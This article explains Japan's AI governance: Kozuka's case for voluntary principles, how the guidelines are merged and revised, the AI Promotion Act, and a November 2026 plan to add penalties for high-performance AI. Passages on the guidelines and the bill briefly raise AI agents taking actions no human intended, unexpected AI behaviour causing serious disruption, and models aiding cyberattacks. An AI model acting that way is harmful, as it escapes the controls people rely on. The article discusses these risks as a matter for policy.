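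Insurance by itself only moves risk from one party to another, but it could add pressure to implement the principles. Some fire insurers refuse to pay unless the customer has installed alarms, and an insurer of AI risks could likewise require customers to implement the principles. Compliance would be hard to check, because after an accident the insurer would need information from suppliers who are not its customers and have little reason to cooperate.

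Kozuka interprets all this using the social scientist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", "voice" and "loyalty". Applied to AI, exit means that people stop buying a product they dislike, voice means that they object and the company responds, and loyalty means that the state makes a rule and everyone obeys it. Kozuka considers voice the most efficient of the three where people disagree about how society should use AI, including where no legal rule exists yet. The argument is strongest for cases like the Misora Hibari song, where reasonable people differ and nobody is in danger. It is weaker where injured people do not know that an AI was involved, or where the company can ignore objections.

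### Where guidelines are not enough

Kozuka himself has raised one of the most serious problems with voluntary rules. In slides for a forum on 1 March 2021, also published by MIC, he asked whether companies that ignore the principles could free-ride on those that follow them. If consumers trust or distrust AI in general, a careless company benefits from trust that its competitors earned. In his 2021 talk, he hoped that customers would pay slightly more for products that respect the principles, which can work only if customers can tell which products those are.

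The same slides contain his clearest call for binding rules. A health app's "optimal" advice may not match what the user wants, for example if it is based on a body fat of 25 per cent when the user is aiming for 15. Sometimes the advice reflects the provider's interests and steers the user towards advertising. Kozuka compared this to advertisements disguised as articles. He wrote that regulation was desirable, for instance under Japan's law against misleading representations, but marked the matter as unresolved.

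Kozuka also firmly opposed some uses of AI, but was less specific about the legal means. When a student asked him in 2021 what he meant by AI development that ignores social values, he described a dictator who orders a facial recognition system to pick out an ethnic group, and a manager who sees a chance to make money. He said Japanese companies should stay out of such work and out of AI weapons, and called for a wider international coalition to prevent the production of such weapons.

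Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, has made the strongest case for going beyond soft law. In "Do AI principles work?", published in an earlier issue of MIC's journal, Shimpo expected a boom in AI principles and proposed giving them a legal basis. Parliament could adopt them as the basic principles of a framework statute, or the law could add them to what companies must disclose. A disclosure duty would make free-riding harder, since a company would have to state publicly what it does about the principles.

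Kozuka's later article suggests a partial answer, though not as a direct reply to Shimpo. If society is still undecided about a use of AI, a regulator has no agreed standard to enforce. That is a good argument against early bans but a weak one against disclosure, because disclosure leaves the decision with the company and gives its critics something to respond to. Disclosure would arguably strengthen the "voice" that Kozuka prefers. Japan has since moved some way in Shimpo's direction. The AI Promotion Act, in full effect since 1 September 2025, sets out basic principles and a general framework, according to CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*.

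Since February 2026, Kozuka has chaired an expert panel on AI and consumer problems for the Consumer Commission, an advisory body in Japan's Cabinet Office. The commission's membership list confirms his identity by giving his full name and post at Gakushuin. He had already served on an earlier panel of the commission, on a "paradigm shift" in consumer law. His new role requires him to consider binding rules, because the panel has to examine both what existing law can do and what new rules or other measures might add. According to the minutes of the panel's first meeting, Kozuka said that policy had concentrated on people who cannot keep up with digital technology. He wanted the panel to look also at people who run into misleading advertisements or spend too much time on their phones because they use the technology fluently.

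The second meeting, on 31 March, dealt with false information and language models. According to the Consumer Commission's *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第2回） 議事録* (2026), Kozuka named three places to intervene: with users, by supporting their own judgement; with senders, by having them label information; and on the platforms where it circulates, by building in something like speed bumps. He added that each option has to be technically possible as well as socially desirable.

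Kozuka then told Naoaki Okazaki, a computer scientist who develops language models, that lawyers tend to assume one can add a separate rule to the program forbidding certain answers, such as instructions for making explosives. He asked whether he was right that this does not fit with a model that learns, and that developers have to correct the model through training instead. Okazaki confirmed this. Earlier in the meeting, however, Okazaki had explained that providers can also put filters around a model to check what users ask and what the model answers, and that these are easier to update than the model. So a statute could still require a provider to block certain answers, even though nobody can write the prohibition into the model as a separate rule.

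Another member, Tetsuya Sakashita, asked in written comments whether the law or industry rules should govern platforms' responsibility, and whether disclosure should be a firm duty or only a duty to make efforts. Kozuka took no side on either question at the meeting. The commission's minutes show that he was still chairing at the fourth and fifth meetings, on 4 and 25 June. The panel scheduled questions of legal design for August to October and its final report for December 2026.

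## What the guidelines led to in Japan and abroad

Like Kozuka's consumer panel, the Japanese government is considering binding rules. In late November 2026 it outlined a bill to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act. The penalties would apply only to providers of highly capable AI, so most companies would still look to non-binding guidelines, which derive partly from the conference's 2017 and 2019 texts. The conference's influence abroad is harder to establish.

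### The G7, the OECD and the G20

Kyoko Yoshinaga, who studies AI governance at Keio University, credits Japan with a large part in shaping the international principles on AI. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) writes that the eight principles Takaichi presented to the G7 in 2016 were a foundation for later discussions, and that the OECD's AI principles of May 2019 reflected them.

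Japan helped put the subject on the agenda, since the OECD adopted its principles three years after Takaichi's proposal. There is less evidence that Japan's wording shaped the OECD's. Yoshinaga cites the conference's own AI Utilization Guidelines for this claim, and Kozuka, who also credited the conference, was a member at the time. In *The Conference toward AI Network Society 2020 Report (Outline)* (2020), MIC described the two sets of guidelines only as consistent with discussions at the OECD.

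The two lists overlap only in part. The OECD's 2019 text had five principles. One is about well-being, sustainability and growth that benefits everyone, and another is about fairness and respect for human values. The other three deal with transparency (including whether a result can be explained), with safe, secure and robust systems, and with accountability. Transparency, security, safety and accountability were also among Japan's eight. The OECD text has no heading for controllability, user assistance or collaboration, the last of which the conference added in 2017. The shared principles are weak evidence of Japanese influence, because many organisations had published AI principles by 2019, and most of their lists included transparency and safety.

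In June 2019, when Japan held the presidency of the G20, the group's ministers adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's and acknowledged the source. Japan's contribution as host was to help bring them to countries outside the OECD, such as China and India.

Japan chaired the G7 again in 2023, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit in May. By December the G7 had adopted a framework with eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Yoshinaga calls it the first international framework to combine principles with a code of conduct, but does not trace any of the eleven principles to the conference. The process continued Japan's 2016 work mostly in its method. Japan again used its turn as host to promote non-binding principles for developers and left each country free to choose its own laws.

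Japan then looked for support beyond the G7. According to Yoshinaga, 58 countries and regions had joined the Friends Group by October 2025. At the joint meeting in March 2026, an MIC official said the supporters included 65 countries and institutions and 38 private organisations, according to MIC's minutes. The Hiroshima texts have also influenced Japan's own guidelines, which now include material on them.

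### From three sets of guidelines to one

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a Cabinet Office council published in 2019, rest on three ideas: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven principles cover human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and, as a single principle, fairness, accountability and transparency. They concern society as a whole, including schools and markets, whereas MIC's guidelines address the people who build, provide or use AI. The 2019 guidelines were meant to help companies apply the Social Principles, but the 2017 text came 20 months before those principles, so it cannot originally have had that purpose.

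According to Yoshinaga, MIC developed principles and looked after public trust, while the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted industry and turned principles into business practice. In 2022 METI published its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, with tools and case studies for managing risk. Companies then had three documents to consult, until MIC and METI updated them and combined them into the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024.

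The merged text keeps the basic design of the conference's work. It is non-binding, it assigns different tasks to different roles (now developers, providers and business users), and companies judge how much care a particular use requires. The headings of the principles changed more. The ten common principles are those of the Social Principles, with fairness, accountability and transparency separated and safety added. Safety had been on MIC's lists since 2016. But collaboration, controllability and user assistance, the most distinctive items of the 2017 text, are no longer separate principles. AI networking is also no longer central.

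The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and updated them in November 2024, March 2025 and March 2026. The latest version, 1.2, covers AI agents and "physical AI" (AI that moves robots and other machines). The online newspaper 日本時事新聞, in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), lists the risks that the ministries added, including actions that no human intended, new openings for attackers and the generation of malicious code. Under the guidelines, companies should build in human judgement and give an agent only the permissions it needs. MIC acknowledges in its own papers that these additions are basic and that the ministries attached them to the older text without reorganizing it. With frequent updates, the guidelines also keep getting longer, as Sudoh, the conference's chair, observed in March 2026 when asking for a short booklet to go with them.

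The ministries plan to publish a more systematic version in late March 2027. Hiroshi Nakagawa, the computer scientist whom Kozuka questioned in 2017, leads a nine-member working group that is revising the part on risks. MIC's draft plans for the wider revision include limiting an AI agent's permissions and stopping it when it behaves abnormally, with separate advice for developers, providers and users. These measures would restore some of what the conference meant by controllability in 2017, a principle Yoshinaga had suggested reviving as AI becomes more autonomous.

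The working group has been less open than the conference was. Its secretariat withheld the explanatory papers for all three meetings from August to October 2026, and the published summaries omit what members said. 日本時事新聞 objects that the group's own rules make publication the norm, and argues that companies could start adapting their checklists if they saw an outline now.

### What the AI Promotion Act asks and allows

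The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with the measures of national and local government. In *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum treats this as a duty to make reasonable efforts and as the only direct obligation on companies.

Hirano, who chairs the study group, gives the wording more weight, pointing out in March 2026 that businesses "must cooperate", while citizens and research institutions need only endeavour to. Hirano also acknowledged that the government had told parliament that businesses, too, need only endeavour to cooperate. A company that does not cooperate faces no penalty on either reading.

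The government's main tools are in Article 16, which lets it collect information on how people develop and use AI and analyse cases in which improper use has infringed someone's rights. On that basis it can offer businesses guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". FPF cites Japanese press reports that the government could probably name the companies involved in serious cases. FPF argues that this could deter companies even without fines, because companies in Japan value their reputation highly.

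The Act also created the AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all the other ministers. On 19 December 2025 the Headquarters adopted guidelines under Article 13, which calls for guidance in line with international norms. These guidelines cover citizens and public bodies as well as companies. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) lists their ten elements, which match the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business. Hirano argues that the AI Guidelines for Business have a very important role under Article 13 and therefore carry more weight as rules than before. That weight is indirect, since neither set of guidelines is binding.

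The government's AI Basic Plan followed a similar timetable, with a first version in December 2025 and a second adopted by the cabinet on 14 July 2026. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributes the early revision to rapid advances in AI and the danger of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the second plan is about using and developing AI, especially agents, robots and systems for particular industries, but it also commits the government to keep reviewing its rules on AI, including the Act. Separately, the government plans to roughly double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models.

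The state can also influence AI suppliers as a customer. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued a guideline on the government's purchase and use of generative AI. Yoshinaga writes that it applies the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to procurement and contracts. A voluntary principle could therefore become a contractual obligation for a supplier.

### Whether companies follow the guidelines

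After finishing its principles, the conference began to collect examples of how companies used them. In its 2020 report, it described companies adopting their own AI principles and setting up internal committees that included outsiders. It recommended publishing a collection of good practice and using checklists so that staff would judge projects consistently. However, the conference had consulted businesses and experts described in MIC's outline as "enthusiastic about AI", so the examples show what willing companies can do but are little guide to other companies.

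More recently, MIC's secretariat surveyed businesses and local governments on whether they knew and used the AI Guidelines for Business. The minutes of March 2026 give no percentages. The results look better than the true position because the business survey went to trade associations in information technology, which an official named Fujimoto said had raised the level of awareness. Jitsuzumi added that the ministries kept sending the guidelines to these same companies. Since all of them would ideally use the text, he wanted the ministries to report that adoption was only partial. Awareness was lower among local governments. The next survey may include other industries.

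At the same meeting, a member named Sakuma presented a survey that the AI Governance Association had conducted of its members about unnoticed uses of AI. Of the 115 companies it approached, 47 gave valid replies. About nine in ten respondents could not tell whether their outside partners and suppliers used AI, and the companies that had done the most about governance were the most aware of such gaps. The survey did not measure compliance, but a company cannot apply the guidelines to a supplier's AI that it does not know about. Businesses that have not joined a governance association are unlikely to know more.

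Some businesses did not cooperate when the government conducted inquiries under Article 16, according to a November 2026 paper by the government working group reviewing the Act. This is the clearest sign of the limits of voluntary cooperation. The paper does not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so it is unclear whether the problem was widespread or mainly involved foreign companies.

### The argument over soft law

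Yoshinaga makes the most developed case for the Japanese approach, citing the familiar fear of stifling the technology, the slowness of legislation, and Japan's need for AI to cope with a shrinking workforce. Companies tend to follow official guidelines even when the law doesn't require it, because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. Large companies also help write the guidelines, as NTT Data and Fujitsu did through the conference, which implicitly commits them to the result. Yoshinaga adds that many technology companies were already following the three older sets of guidelines, but gives no figures.

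Yoshinaga also stresses that binding laws support the guidelines. Japan regulates high-speed algorithmic trading under its financial law, requires fairness and transparency from digital platforms, and has amended its traffic law to allow highly automated driving under certain conditions. The Diet can loosen or tighten such laws. In July 2026 it eased restrictions on the use of personal data for AI development and strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

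Guidelines are faster to change than legislation, but the advantage is smaller than supporters suggest. The ministries updated theirs three times in two years. The government took only 15 months after the Act came fully into force to outline an amendment, though the Diet has yet to debate it.

Critics on the left object that non-binding rules do nothing for people whose rights AI companies infringe. In August 2026, amid concern about copyright, a government panel approved draft transparency principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, complained in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) that the principles had no legal force or penalties and neglected the protection of rights. An injured person can still sue under ordinary law, but the outcome is hard to predict. METI published a guide to civil liability for AI in April 2026. The Japan Association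 of New Economy, which represents technology and internet businesses, said in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the guide relied on too few cases to be of much use to companies planning a service.

The association wants self-regulation through guidelines to remain the norm, but it argues that companies have no incentive to follow soft law unless doing so reduces their liability or penalties when something goes wrong. Reducing liability would go further than Kozuka's request to MIC, which relied on the existing law of negligence, and could leave injured people worse off. If businesses themselves doubt that concern for reputation is enough to make companies comply, Yoshinaga's account of why they do looks less convincing.

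Foreign developers are a further difficulty, since many of the most capable models come from abroad. Yoshinaga expects foreign developers that ignore the guidelines to risk restrictions or closer supervision. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, told the government's working group that rules that do not reach foreign providers would put most of the burden on domestic companies. Binding rules face the same problem, and members of the group asked how Japan would enforce a statute against companies overseas.

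### The plan to add penalties

Yoshinaga conceded in November 2025 that the Japanese model depends on trust, and that the government might need stronger measures if soft law failed to ensure responsible conduct. A year later the government was preparing such measures. On 9 November 2026 Takaichi, by then prime minister, told an international meeting on AI security that Japan would review the Act.

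A seven-member working group had begun the detailed work on 28 October. Its chair is George Shishido, who proposed the wording on discrimination in 2018, and its members include Naoaki Okazaki, the computer scientist who answered Kozuka's questions in March. Kozuka is not a member. At the first meeting, members said the voluntary system for gathering information worked in some respects but not in others. One member doubted that Article 16 allows the government to ask for reports before any infringement has occurred.

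The government working group's secretariat proposed new binding rules only for specified risks from AI systems above a certain level of performance, as 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Existing laws and guidelines would cover other risks from those systems and all risks from other AI systems. The specified risks include AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and AI whose unexpected behaviour causes serious disruption.

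| | The Act in force | The outline of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of businesses | Cooperate with government measures | Providers of high-performance AI take measures to make it safe |
| Information | The government makes inquiries, without penalties for refusal | Providers report serious harm and answer official demands for reports |
| Powers of the state | Guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures | Recommendations and orders as well |
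| Penalties | None | For breaching a reporting duty or an order |

The penalties would be "indirect". If a provider neglected its safety measures, the government would first demand a report or call for specific improvements, and could impose a penalty only if the provider failed to comply. 日本時事新聞 reports that the rules would also apply to foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. Companies that only build someone else's AI into their products would probably not have to meet all the duties.

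The group had not decided where to set the level of performance. The European Union presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold for frontier models is 10^26. One member objected that the amount of computing needed would fall, so Japan should also test what a model can do.

AI companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group on 11 November that voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any legal duty to report, which would give a voluntary international scheme some legal effect in Japan. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed obligations that apply before a company releases a model.

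On 27 November the government outlined a bill along these lines. It would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, report serious incidents and obey official orders, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum penalties at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and a year in prison for individuals. The working group's outline gave no amounts, and the Diet could still change the penalties. For comparison, the maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is about $21,000, according to FPF, while the European Union can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

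The government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council has also begun to discuss loosening regulations that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finalize its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.
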